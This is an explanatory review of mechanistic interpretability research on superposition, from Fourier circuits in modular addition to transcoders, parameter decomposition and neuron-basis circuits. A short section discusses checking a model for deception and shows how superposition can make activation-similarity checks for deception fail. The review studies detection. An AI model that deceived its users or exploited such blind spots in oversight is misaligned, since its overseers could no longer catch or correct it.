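Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. The answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network reads a, b and an equals sign, and outputs a score, called a logit, for each of the 113 possible answers. Its residual stream has 128 dimensions and its feed-forward layer has 512 neurons. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right too.

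The network places the numbers around a circle, so that adding becomes turning. Let θ = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, called the frequency. The embedding supplies the sine and cosine of θa and θb, and the attention and feed-forward layers combine them:

cos θ(a + b) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb

sin θ(a + b) = sin θa cos θb + cos θa sin θb.

The output weights then score each answer c with

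cos θ(a + b − c) = cos θ(a + b) cos θc + sin θ(a + b) sin θc,

which reaches its maximum of 1 only at the correct answer. For any given c, cos θc and sin θc are fixed numbers, so this last step is just a weighted sum.

The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One would be enough in principle, but the margin between the correct answer and some wrong ones would be tiny. With frequency 14 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, one step short of a full circle. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the same wrong answer scores 1.4.

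The change of basis that exposes this rule acts on the space of input numbers, not on the neurons. Each dimension of the residual stream has 113 embedding weights, one for each input number. Nanda and colleagues rewrote each list of 113 weights in the discrete Fourier basis, which consists of a constant, 56 cosines and 56 sines. With suitable scaling, this is a rotation of the 113-dimensional space in which each input number has its own axis. In the new basis, only six frequencies had non-negligible weights, and the later layers made significant use of five of them.

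They applied the same transform across the 113 answers in the matrix that maps the 512 neurons to the logits. Ten components, the sine and cosine of each of the five frequencies, reproduced this matrix with an error below 0.55 per cent of its norm. Each component corresponds to one direction in the space of neurons. Along each direction, cos θ(a + b) or sin θ(a + b) explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the activations. Keeping only these directions halved the network's loss, and removing them made its predictions worse than uniform guessing.

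The algorithm therefore needs only ten directions in a space of 512 dimensions, so the counting argument does not rule out a change of basis that recovers them. Even the 113 numbers could each have their own dimension in the 128-dimensional residual stream. The neuron basis was also quite informative. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance, and replacing those neurons with the fitted expressions raised the loss by only 3 per cent.

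The Fourier basis also made it possible to detect progress that was not visible in the network's answers. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, predictions rebuilt from the five frequencies alone began to improve while the network's loss on unseen pairs stayed flat.

This worked because the basis suits the task. Sines and cosines are the natural coordinates for adding on a circle, and the periodic patterns in the weights were easy to see. Nobody knows of a comparable basis for predicting ordinary text. Nanda and colleagues also point out that the analysis took a lot of manual effort for one small network with one circuit.

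### Connections that are not in the algorithm

When features outnumber dimensions, the weights are misleading even to a reader who knows every feature direction. Suppose that a neuron in the next layer applies the weights r to the activations h. Its input is

r·h = f₁(r·w₁) + f₂(r·w₂) + … + f_d(r·w_d),

so r·wⱼ is its effective weight on feature j. The table gives these weights for two neurons that read from the pentagon. The first is meant to pass on feature 1 and uses r = w₁. The second is meant to compute f₁ + 0.3f₂ and uses r = w₁ + 0.3w₂.

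| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron, intended | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First neuron, effective | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| Second neuron, intended | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second neuron, effective | 1.093 | 0.609 | −0.716 | −1.052 | 0.066 |

Four of the five connections in the first neuron's effective weights are there only because the feature directions overlap. Someone who took these weights at face value would conclude that the neuron detects feature 1 unless feature 3 or 4 is present, with a little support from features 2 and 5, and could easily find that rule sensible. Discarding the small weights would not recover the algorithm, because the second neuron's largest accidental weight, −1.052 on feature 4, is more than three times the size of its intended weight on feature 2.

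*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these accidental connections interference weights. In the first neuron, the squares of the interference weights add up to 1.5, compared with 1 for the intended connection. For 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, with readouts at full strength, the earlier bound implies that this ratio averages at least 99 to 1. A complete table of effective weights would then consist mostly of interference.

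These connections do affect what the network computes, and they give an attacker more ways to change an output. If an attacker can change the features in the pentagon by a total length of 0.1, the right combination moves the neuron's input by 0.158, compared with at most 0.1 if the directions were perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks as superposition formed, and that vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. Interference weights therefore belong in an exact description of the network, but not in a description of the algorithm that training was approximating.

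To tell intended weights from interference weights, Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a toy model from different random starts, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The intended weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a second toy model, where 128 features in 16 dimensions had to implement a more complicated set of connections, intended and interference weights overlapped in size. A more principled test is to delete a connection and measure whether the loss rises. But the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features, so ten million features in each of two layers would give 10¹⁴ connections to test.

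A weight may also belong to more than one part of the algorithm. Suppose a network has to double two features and stores them as an opposed pair in one dimension. A single weight of 2 then doubles both. If the network's weights were the sum of the weights for its separate tasks, this weight would be 4. Some methods for decomposing weights assume that weights add up in this way, and Olah and colleagues use this example to question that assumption.

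### A connection from "IN" to "utions"

Interference weights also occur in a trained language model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer transformer with 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The paper replaces the feed-forward layer's neurons with a learned dictionary of 4,096 features, then multiplies out the weight matrices to get the effective weight between every directly connected pair of tokens, positions, features and outputs. This turns 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million effective weights.

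The token "IN" had its largest direct connection to the output "utions", even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. The connection can therefore only make predictions worse. The researchers measured a connection's effectiveness by how much its weight changes the model's output probabilities on real text. By this measure, the connection to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the best connections from "IN". The most effective ones included plausible continuations in capital letters, such as "T" and "E".

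Large weights are sometimes informative. One feature for Chinese text had its largest connections to Chinese punctuation and fragments of Chinese characters, and these connections helped the model. Across the network, though, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size.

Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the connections raised the loss by 0.01 nats (the unit of the model's loss), and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.1, which is strong evidence that most of the effective weights don't matter. Filtering out interference also made individual connections easier to read, but the whole description is still long. With 70 per cent removed, about 99 million connections remain, far more than the original network has parameters.

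### Absolute values with too few neurons

In the examples so far, features share dimensions while they pass from one place to another. Neurons can also share the work of computing new features. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each of 100 features, using a hidden layer of 40 neurons. One absolute value normally takes two neurons, because

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

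Dedicated neurons could therefore handle only 20 of the features. When the features were dense, each neuron served a single feature. As the features became sparser, some neurons began to serve several, starting with the less important ones, and at the highest sparsity every neuron served many.

In one of these networks, Elhage and colleagues worked out how features share neurons. A simple approach would give a neuron input weights of 1 on x₁ and −1 on x₂, and connect it to both outputs with weight 1. The neuron would handle positive values of x₁ and negative values of x₂, and other neurons would handle the rest. But if x₁ were 1 or x₂ were −1 while the other input was 0, the other input's output would receive a false value of 1.

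The trained network used unequal weights instead. The neuron had input weights of about 2 and −½, and output weights of about ½ and 2.

| Active feature | Neuron's activation | Sent to output 1 | Sent to output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| x₂ = −1 | ½ | ¼ | 1 |

Each feature still gets the correct value of 1 at its own output. The false signal from x₂ at output 1 has fallen to ¼, but the one from x₁ at output 2 has risen to 4. A second neuron cancels the larger signal by strongly inhibiting output 2 when x₁ is positive. This makes the total negative, so the ReLU on the output sets it to zero. The inhibition also makes output 2 wrong when both features are active, but this is rare if they are sparse.

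In the weights, feature 1 seems to excite output 2 strongly along one path and inhibit it strongly along another. The intended function contains neither connection, since |x₂| does not depend on x₁. The two paths make sense only together, as a way of cancelling interference. Elhage and colleagues could recognise the pattern because they knew the features and the function in advance, and even then they could explain a few weights only tentatively.

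### Every pairwise AND at once

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a network designed to take sharing much further. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the network computes the AND of every pair, which is 1 only if both features are 1. One neuron can compute the AND of one pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons.

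In the shared version, each neuron receives a random subset of the features, all with weight 1, and has a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two of its features are present. To read the AND of a pair, one averages all the neurons connected to both features.

Suppose there are 40,000 neurons, each connected to a random 5 per cent of the 1,000 features. Any pair of features then has about 100 neurons in common. If both features are present and nothing else is, all of these neurons have the value 1 and so does the average. If only one of the pair is present, along with one unrelated feature, about five of the 100 neurons also happen to receive the unrelated feature. Those five become active and the average is 0.05, which is easy to distinguish from 1. (These are typical values, and a guarantee for every pair needs a larger margin.)

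A neuron in this layer has about 50 input features and responds to any of 1,225 pairs of them, so examining it alone wouldn't reveal any particular AND. Rotating the layer wouldn't help, because there are far more ANDs than dimensions.

Hänni and colleagues prove that if only a fixed number of the d features are present at once, a width of about (log d)⁸/ε² is enough to read the AND of every pair to within an error ε. If the input features already share dimensions, the layer first has to read them with some error, and the sufficient width is about √d/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The first result describes how the width grows with d, but it is of little use for networks of practical size. Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ d)⁸ is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. An error of 0.1 multiplies this by 100. If we ignore the unknown constant in the formula, the result is more than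 the 5 × 10¹¹ neurons needed to give each pair its own.

Errors also accumulate when one such layer feeds another. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate computing layers with layers that push each feature's value back towards 0 or 1. They argue that a network of width m can then imitate a logic circuit many layers deep, with about m^1.5 gates in each layer, on nearly all inputs that activate few gates in any layer. They cite experiments on GPT-2, in which small changes to the activations hardly affected the output, as weak evidence that real models also correct errors.

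### Storing features and computing them

A layer can store exponentially many sparse features, as the packing argument showed. But *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that, for the families of tasks it studies, a network of width m can compute at most about m²/log m features.

Their proof counts tasks instead of directions. Suppose a network must permute d on-off features, so that each output copies a different input. There are d! ways to do this. If one architecture can perform any of them with the right weights, each permutation needs different weights, so the weights must contain at least log₂(d!) bits, or roughly d log₂ d. A square weight matrix for a layer of width m has m² entries, so if each holds a fixed number of bits, m² must grow at least as fast as d log d.

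The next table applies this to a single matrix of 8-bit weights and compares the result with a width that is enough to store the features. The storage figures are for at most two active features and overlaps of at most 0.25. An inactive feature then reads at most 0.5 and an active one at least 0.75.

| Number of features | Width sufficient to store them | Minimum width to permute them in any order |
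|---|---|---|
| A million | 884 | 1,520 |
| A trillion | 1,768 | 2.2 million |

For a million features the two widths are of the same order. The gap becomes enormous only for larger numbers.

The bound is unusually general in that it holds for any activation function, for inputs with only two active features, and for networks that are wrong on a fixed share of inputs, provided that share is below one half. But it assumes the outputs come in a specified order, and Adler and Shavit's bound for unordered outputs is weaker. More layers or more bits per weight also allow more tasks at the same width. Most importantly, the bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform every task in a family, and any single task may be much easier.

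This is why the result is compatible with that of Hänni and colleagues. Computing all the ANDs is one task, so there are no alternatives to count. The readout vectors specify which AND belongs to which output, and they don't add to the layer's width.

Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches their bound. It computes any chosen list of d′ ANDs exactly with about √d′ log d′ neurons per layer and a constant number of layers, again with at most two active inputs. In the basic form, both inputs to each AND feed into a random set of neurons assigned to that output. With a bias of −1, those neurons stay active only if both inputs are present. A further step averages over the set and removes the noise from overlaps with other sets. This works well for inputs that take part in few ANDs, and the construction handles the others differently. Adler, Shavit and Dan Alistarh later found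 the same routing in small networks trained by gradient descent, so training can produce such schemes, at least on the task they were designed for.

### The dispute over compressed computation

The *Compressed Computation* paper on the AND problem (2025) distinguishes computation in superposition from compressed computation. Computation in superposition works on features that already share dimensions, while compressed computation means computing more functions than there are neurons, even if each input has its own axis. Other researchers call both "computation in superposition".

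*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) seemed to have found a network that learned to do this without anyone designing it. The network had 50 neurons and had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features, whose values ranged from −1 to 1. If it had computed 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest, its loss would have been 0.0833 per active feature, because the average of ReLU(x)² is 1/6 and only the ignored half would add to the loss. The trained network had a lower loss, apparently because its neurons were helping to compute all 100 features.

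Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The network stored its 100 inputs along random directions in 1,000 dimensions and had a residual connection that carried them past the neurons to the output. Random directions are only nearly perpendicular, with typical overlaps of about 0.03, so each input leaked slightly into the other outputs. Training therefore rewarded the neurons for correcting the leaks as well as for computing ReLUs. Their target was in effect

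ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the entries of M are the overlaps with their signs reversed.

Bhagat and colleagues then varied M directly. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat a loss of 0.0833 on sparse inputs. A network trained with M and then retrained without it immediately returned to that loss. Up to a point, larger entries in M gave a larger advantage, and the directions the neurons read and wrote lay mostly among the 50 most important directions of M. This is good evidence that the linear term produced the advantage, although the experiments give no error bars and Bhagat and colleagues did not fully work out how the network exploits M. The accidental overlaps had become part of the task, and the low loss looked like evidence of shared computation.

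In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) studied the clean version of the problem by removing the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x). (Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers in the dispute.) The network still learned only half the features when trained with the usual squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well when trained with the fourth power of the error.

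The exponent applied to the errors affects whether a network does better by neglecting some features or by spreading the error across all of them. Suppose a network can make an error of 1 on one feature and none on another, or an error of 0.8 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so neglecting one feature is better. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, so spreading the error is better. Every exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, led the network to spread the error. By the fourth-power measure, computing half the features perfectly was about 28 times worse than the trained solution.

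Each feature in the network had a code of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belonged to the codes of 10 to 12 features. The input weights were about 0.34 for neurons in a feature's code and slightly negative for the others. The output weights came close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, which is the matrix that comes nearest to undoing them. To test whether the choice of neurons identifies the feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations that one feature produced in its own code onto the neurons of another feature's code of the same length. In every case, the second feature had the strongest output.

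Given the codes, three numbers were enough to rebuild a network with a loss only 1.13 times the original's: one input weight for neurons in the code, one for the rest, and an output scale. A code that the researchers designed, with five neurons for each feature and little overlap, did equally well. The description is still incomplete because the input weights within a code vary, and differences in how many features each neuron serves explain only about two-thirds of that variation. The shared network is also less accurate than one with a neuron for every feature. Its outputs are too small, with an average slope of about 0.81 according to Shi and colleagues, because shrinking them limits interference.

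The reverse engineering succeeded here even though no rotation of the layer could give each of the 100 features its own coordinate. The right unit of description was a set of neurons. But the researchers knew all the features in advance, because each had its own input axis, and they could read each feature's code directly from one column of the weight matrix. In the middle of a language model, they would have had to find the features first.

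### A compiled program under compression

Researchers can also start with a known algorithm and build a network from it. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond roughly to what attention and feed-forward layers do. The compiler gives each variable its own subspace of the residual stream, perpendicular to the others, so the compiled network has a basis that matches the program exactly.

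One program computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". The compiled network uses 14 dimensions. Lindner and colleagues trained a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, leaving all other weights fixed. The network performed essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with 14.

In the version with 8 dimensions, the variables that matter most for the task, such as the running fraction and the marker for "x", mostly kept dimensions of their own. The inputs for other letters disappeared, since the program does not need them. The markers for position, only one of which is active at a time, shared dimensions. Most of this agrees with the toy models, although this network carries out several steps. Two variables that both record whether the current token is "x" also overlapped, but in their case because they carry nearly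 the same information. Compressing the stream with PCA did not single out the variables that the program needs.

Compiled networks like this can test interpretation methods because the correct answer is known. Lindner and colleagues regard success on them as a minimum requirement, since they are much simpler than trained language models. Compressing the networks makes them more realistic but can also make the known answer wrong. A second program sorts a list by computing each number's target position and then moving the number there. After compression, the network still sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. The original network stored the target position as a set of markers, one for each possible position, while the compressed one seems to have stored it as a single number along one direction. A researcher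 who relied on the source code would look for several features where the compressed network had only one, and couldn't detect the mistake from its outputs, which were correct for nearly every list.

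## Reverse engineering large models without a feature basis

The researchers who reverse engineered these small networks knew the features in advance. Nobody has a list of a large language model's features, and a rotation can't supply one if the features outnumber the dimensions. Elhage and colleagues described three approaches in 2022. Researchers can train models that have no superposition, or they can look for an overcomplete dictionary in an ordinary model after training. They can also combine the two by changing the model just enough to make its dictionary easier to find. Elhage and colleagues thought all three were possible if a much weaker model is acceptable, but very difficult if the model has to be competitive.

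### Why the list has to be complete

Researchers wanted a list of all a model's features for safety reasons. One example is enough to show that a model can deceive its users, but to show that it never will, researchers have to rule out every mechanism that could produce deception, including kinds nobody has thought of. With a complete list, they could at least check each feature. Elhage and colleagues call this a significant step towards showing that certain circuits don't exist. It would not be a proof, since harmful behaviour could also come from an unexpected combination of harmless features.

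If every neuron represents one feature, a list of the neurons is a list of the features. If features share neurons, a researcher who had all the feature directions could use compressed sensing to convert the activations into those of a larger network with one neuron per feature. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat listing the features and "solving superposition" as the same problem.

A dictionary can score well and still lack a feature that matters. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who are presumably mentioned in far fewer than one in a million tokens. Suppose that 100 equally strong features with nearly perpendicular directions are active on a typical token. A dictionary that lacks a feature found on one token in a million then fails to reconstruct about one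 part in 100 million of the activations' average squared length. Current dictionaries often fail to reconstruct a fifth or more, so nobody would notice the missing feature from this score.

A simpler check compares a model's activations with those from known examples of deception, but superposition makes this unreliable too. Suppose feature 1 of the pentagon represents deception and features 2 and 5 are harmless. If features 2 and 5 both have the value 1 and the others are 0, the activations are 0.618w₁, which has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with the deception direction. An exact match like this is unlikely in a wide layer, but smaller accidental overlaps can still raise the similarity.

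### Replacing a layer with sparse features

Most work on large models has followed the second route. A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, so it leaves out how the network computed them. A transcoder goes further by imitating a whole feed-forward layer. It receives the layer's input x and learns to reproduce the layer's output y:

z = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ) and ŷ = Dz + b.

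The transcoder's z has many more entries than the layer has neurons, and a penalty keeps most of them at zero. Each entry is a feature that reads from the residual stream through a row of Wₑ and writes to it through a column of D. If an earlier feature writes the direction dᵢ and a later one reads with the weights eⱼ, the direct link between them has strength eⱼ·dᵢ on every input, apart from the effect of normalisation. On a particular input, the link contributes zᵢ(eⱼ·dᵢ).

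Interference affects these links as it does any other effective weights, and with millions of features, a complete table of links would be unmanageable. But if only 100 features are active in each layer on a given token, only 10,000 links between two layers can carry a signal on that token. An attribution graph maps the important links on one input. Ameisen and others introduced the method in 2025, and Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies it to a mechanism that researchers already understood.

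Researchers also trace links through attention and normalisation by holding fixed the quantities that make those steps nonlinear, such as the attention pattern and the divisor in the normalisation. The remaining computation is linear, so each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features. The resulting account is accurate only for the text under study, because another text would produce a different attention pattern.

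The best-known result concerns questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Lindsey and others found features for Texas, which the question doesn't mention, on the path from Dallas to the answer. This is more informative than a list of active features because it gives an order of steps that researchers can test by changing the middle one.

### The error that remains

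A transcoder never matches its layer perfectly. Researchers can add the difference between the layer's output and the transcoder's, y − ŷ, to the graph as a separate error term so that the contributions add up exactly. Suppose a later feature receives an input of 1, of which 0.5 comes from one feature, 0.2 from another and 0.3 from the error term. The 0.3 from the error term is unexplained. The error is also a different vector on each input, so a label for it can't be reused. Without the error terms, mistakes in early layers alter the inputs to later transcoders, which may then activate the wrong features.

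Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much such errors matter for sparse autoencoders by working out how much training it would take to reach the same loss. Inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream usually reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Studying a circuit requires several autoencoders at once, which could reduce performance further.

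The usual way of reporting the loss made the damage look small. Suppose that zeroing a layer raises the loss by 10, while inserting the autoencoder raises it by 0.4. The standard score is then 96 per cent of the loss recovered. But suppose also that the reducible part of the loss was 1 after training, and that it scales as training compute to the power −0.15. Raising it to 1.4 then gives the loss of a model trained with only about a tenth of the compute.

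Leo Gao largely agreed with Bushnaq and called the standard score misleadingly high, but wanted a second measure of how well people can explain the features. Neel Nanda pointed out that the right scaling curve is usually hard to find, which makes the conversion to computation uncertain, and guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway. Bushnaq's figures are for autoencoders from 2024. A dictionary that badly damages next-token prediction may also still contain the features that explain a particular answer.

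### Whose structure does a dictionary describe?

Even if the error were zero, a dictionary might describe regularities in the texts that researchers feed to the model rather than units of the model's computation, because activations depend on those texts as well as on the model's weights.

Suppose that the layer in which French and cooking each have their own neuron is followed by a layer that uses the two neurons for different purposes. A dictionary trained only on French recipes, in which both features always have the same value, needs just one entry, along the diagonal. A dictionary trained on a mixture of French news and English recipes needs two. The network is the same in both cases, but only the second dictionary separates the two features as the next layer does. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on different collections of text and found that the choice of data can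 have a large effect.

Transcoders partly answer the objection, because they have to reproduce what a layer does to its input. But two different procedures can give the same outputs. The network that adds modulo 113 uses sines and cosines. In principle, a transcoder could imitate its feed-forward layer with one entry for each of the 12,769 pairs of numbers, active only for that pair. It would match the layer exactly and be as sparse as possible. Anyone who read the entries would wrongly conclude that the network had memorised a table.

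The model clearly contributes something to the dictionary. In the chess experiments, dictionaries could reconstruct the board from a trained model but not from an untrained one, although both received the same kind of games. Any resemblance between the model's units and the regularities of the text is also no accident, because a model must learn many of those regularities to predict text well. Researchers can test an entry by changing it and observing what later layers do. It is therefore reasonable to use a dictionary as a source of hypotheses about the model, but not to assume that every entry is one of the model's units. Researchers have to repeat the intervention test for each entry that matters.

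### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights themselves, and Shi and colleagues therefore put it in a different family from dictionaries and transcoders. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun and colleagues write all of a network's weights as a sum of components,

W = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …,

and impose three requirements. The components must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be simple. A natural measure of simplicity is rank, since a matrix of rank one reads a single direction and writes a single direction.

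In the pentagon, W has two rows and five columns. Let Pᵢ contain the direction wᵢ in column i and zeros everywhere else. The five components add up to W, and when only feature 1 is active, P₁ alone gives the right activations. The five directions are linearly dependent because they lie in a plane, but the five matrices are linearly independent. A change of basis can recover at most m features from m activations, but the weight matrix of a layer with m inputs and m outputs can have up to m² linearly independent components, or a million if m is 1,000.

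The choice of inputs still matters, because the weights alone often allow several decompositions. Take a layer that copies French and cooking without changing them, so that W is the 2 by 2 identity matrix. One can split it into a component for each neuron:

(1 0; 0 1) = (1 0; 0 0) + (0 0; 0 1),

where a semicolon separates the rows. But the components that copy the two diagonals also add up to the identity:

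(1 0; 0 1) = (½ ½; ½ ½) + (½ −½; −½ ½).

All four components have rank one. A French text that isn't about cooking needs only the first component of the neuron split but both components of the diagonal split, so the requirement to use few components favours the neurons. If all the texts were French recipes with equal values for the two features, the same requirement would favour the diagonals. Decomposing the weights removes the need to rebuild activations, but the result still depends on the data.

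Braun and colleagues demonstrated their method on small networks, where they could compare the components with an expected answer. That answer was wrong for at least one of the networks, the one with 50 neurons whose low loss Bhagat and colleagues later traced to accidental overlaps. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it has to estimate which of many components matter on each input. And it assumes that separate mechanisms add up in the weights, which fails for the single weight that doubles both features of an opposed pair.

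### Training with mostly zero weights

The first of the three routes is to remove superposition by changing the model instead of the analysis. This is easy in toy models. Elhage and colleagues did it by adding a penalty on the sum of the hidden activations' absolute values, but this raised the loss. They expected removing superposition to raise the loss in language models too, because so many features are rare that sharing neurons among them may make a model behave like a much larger one.

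They also gave a reason for hope: the real constraint on a model is computation, rather than the number of neurons. If a model used computation only for active neurons, splitting a shared neuron into one neuron per feature would require no extra computation on most inputs. It would require more only when two of the features occur together, and those are the inputs on which sharing causes errors. Mixture-of-experts models partly do this by running only a few of their subnetworks on each input, and the toy versions that Chaudhari and colleagues trained tended to store about one feature per dimension.

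*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* limits connections instead. Training forces most of the model's weights to be zero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few places. Overlapping features use up more of the limited nonzero weights. In a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions, writing a feature that points in a random direction takes about 1,000 nonzero weights, whereas writing a feature on a single axis takes one.

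The constraint also gives the stream a privileged basis. In an ordinary transformer, one can rotate the stream and adjust the weights to compensate, but this turns zeros in the weights into nonzero numbers. Rotating both sides of the matrix (1 0; 0 0) by 45 degrees gives a matrix with four entries of size ½. If the weights must keep their zeros, the stream cannot be rotated freely, which favors features that line up with its axes.

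To find the circuit for a task, the researchers remove as many nodes as they can while the model still performs it, and replace each removed node's activation with its average over the pretraining data. The resulting circuits often contain neurons and residual stream coordinates that correspond to natural concepts, with a few connections that people can interpret directly. But making the weights sparser reduces the model's capability, and pruning for one task doesn't show what the same neurons do in other texts.

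*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* therefore aims for a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, that could help researchers develop a general theory. It also reports preliminary results on using sparse models to explain an existing dense one, which resembles the combined route. Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that even a weak model without superposition would be a valuable research tool, because its features could serve as a reference when studying ordinary models. This would require checking that the two kinds of model use the same features.

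### A basis chosen by how layers interact

One project returned to a linear change of basis, but chose the basis by a different criterion from PCA or ICA. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) provides the theory. A network is degenerate if its weights can change without changing what it computes. For example, if two neurons always have equal activations, their effect on a neuron in the next layer depends only on the sum of the two connecting weights, so the weight pairs (3, 1), (2, 2) and (0, 4) are interchangeable. In the simplest case, a network with N parameters, of which N_free can vary in this way, has only N − N_free effective parameters. The choice among equivalent weights can hide structure, so a description that doesn't depend on that choice should be easier to interpret.

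Bushnaq and colleagues identify three sources of this freedom. A layer's activations can be linearly dependent, as in the example, the gradients passed back to it can be linearly dependent, and some of its ReLUs can be active on exactly the same inputs. The earlier proof that one can't mix neurons before a ReLU used an input on which one neuron was positive and the other negative. If the data contains no such input, one can replace the two neurons with positive mixtures of them and undo the mixing in the next weights.

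*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) turns the first two sources into a practical method. The method drops directions that don't affect the output and aligns the remaining axes with singular vectors of the Jacobian between neighbouring layers, so that each feature should interact with few features in the next layer. It also orders the features by their effect on that layer. Garrett Baker's search for a sparse Jacobian had a similar goal.

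Singular vectors can always make a single linear step sparse, whatever its features mean. Suppose that a layer multiplies the values for French and cooking by

(3 1; 1 3).

Each output depends on both inputs. Rotating the inputs and outputs by 45 degrees makes the matrix diagonal, with entries 4 and 2, so the layer now multiplies the (rescaled) sum of the inputs by 4 and their difference by 2. This reduces four connections to two, but the new coordinates mix French with cooking. Sparse interactions are informative only when they are hard to achieve, which happens when the Jacobian varies between inputs or when one basis has to suit both the layer before and the layer after.

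The method isolated the relevant features in a network for modular addition and in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and its graphs of interactions helped the researchers interpret them. It did not work well on two language models, GPT-2 Small and the much smaller Tinystories-1M. In some cases the interactions were sparser than with PCA, but they were still fairly dense, and the features were no easier to interpret.

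The failure is only weak evidence for superposition. It would be expected if those layers hold more features than dimensions, since the method returns at most one feature per dimension, but it could also have other causes. Language models may have denser interactions than small networks, or their Jacobians may vary too much between texts for one fixed basis to work for all of them.

### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

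The neuron basis works better than its reputation suggests, according to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a paper from the research organisation Transluce. The paper studies how Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". The researchers scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, kept the highest-scoring neurons, and tested the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs.

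They tested a circuit in two ways. The model's preference between the verbs should remain when they kept the circuit's neurons and set all the others to their average activations, and it should disappear when they set only the circuit's neurons to their averages. About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests, counting the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two. The model has nearly 459,000 neurons, with 14,336 in each of its 32 layers.

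Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse than autoencoder features, partly because they used the output of each feed-forward layer instead of its neurons' activations. The output is a fixed linear function of those activations, yet circuits built from its coordinates needed about 100 times as many units. The researchers suggest this is because the nonlinear step privileges the neurons' axes but not the output's. The rest of the gap closed when they scored the neurons with RelP, which treats the nonlinear steps as linear for the sentence at hand, then multiplies the change in each neuron's activation by the neuron's estimated effect on the model's output. Neurons then gave circuits as small as those made of autoencoder features.

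Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error, because they are part of the model. The approach works for more than grammar. On the question about cities, states and capitals, the researchers found small sets of neurons for each step, such as going from a city to its state, and could change the answer by altering those neurons.

These results are consistent with superposition. Suppose a neuron's activation is s + 0.8c, where s represents whether the subject is plural and c represents whether the text is about cooking. In sentences about athletes and managers, c is always zero, so the neuron appears to detect only plurals. Even if c had some other constant value, setting the neuron to its average would preserve c's contribution, so the test would still not reveal it. The experiment shows that a few neurons can account for a particular behaviour on a particular kind of text, but not that each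 neuron has one meaning across all texts.

Elhage and colleagues had already warned that explaining a network on a narrow set of inputs isn't enough for safety, which requires explanations that hold for every input, including unfamiliar ones. In their toy models, features that occur together tended to have perpendicular directions, so a network's activations on a narrow set of inputs can look free of superposition.

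### Are the neurons clean after all?

Cammarata, one of the people who first described superposition, makes a more radical challenge in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the original evidence. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in those neurons for later layers to read out. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

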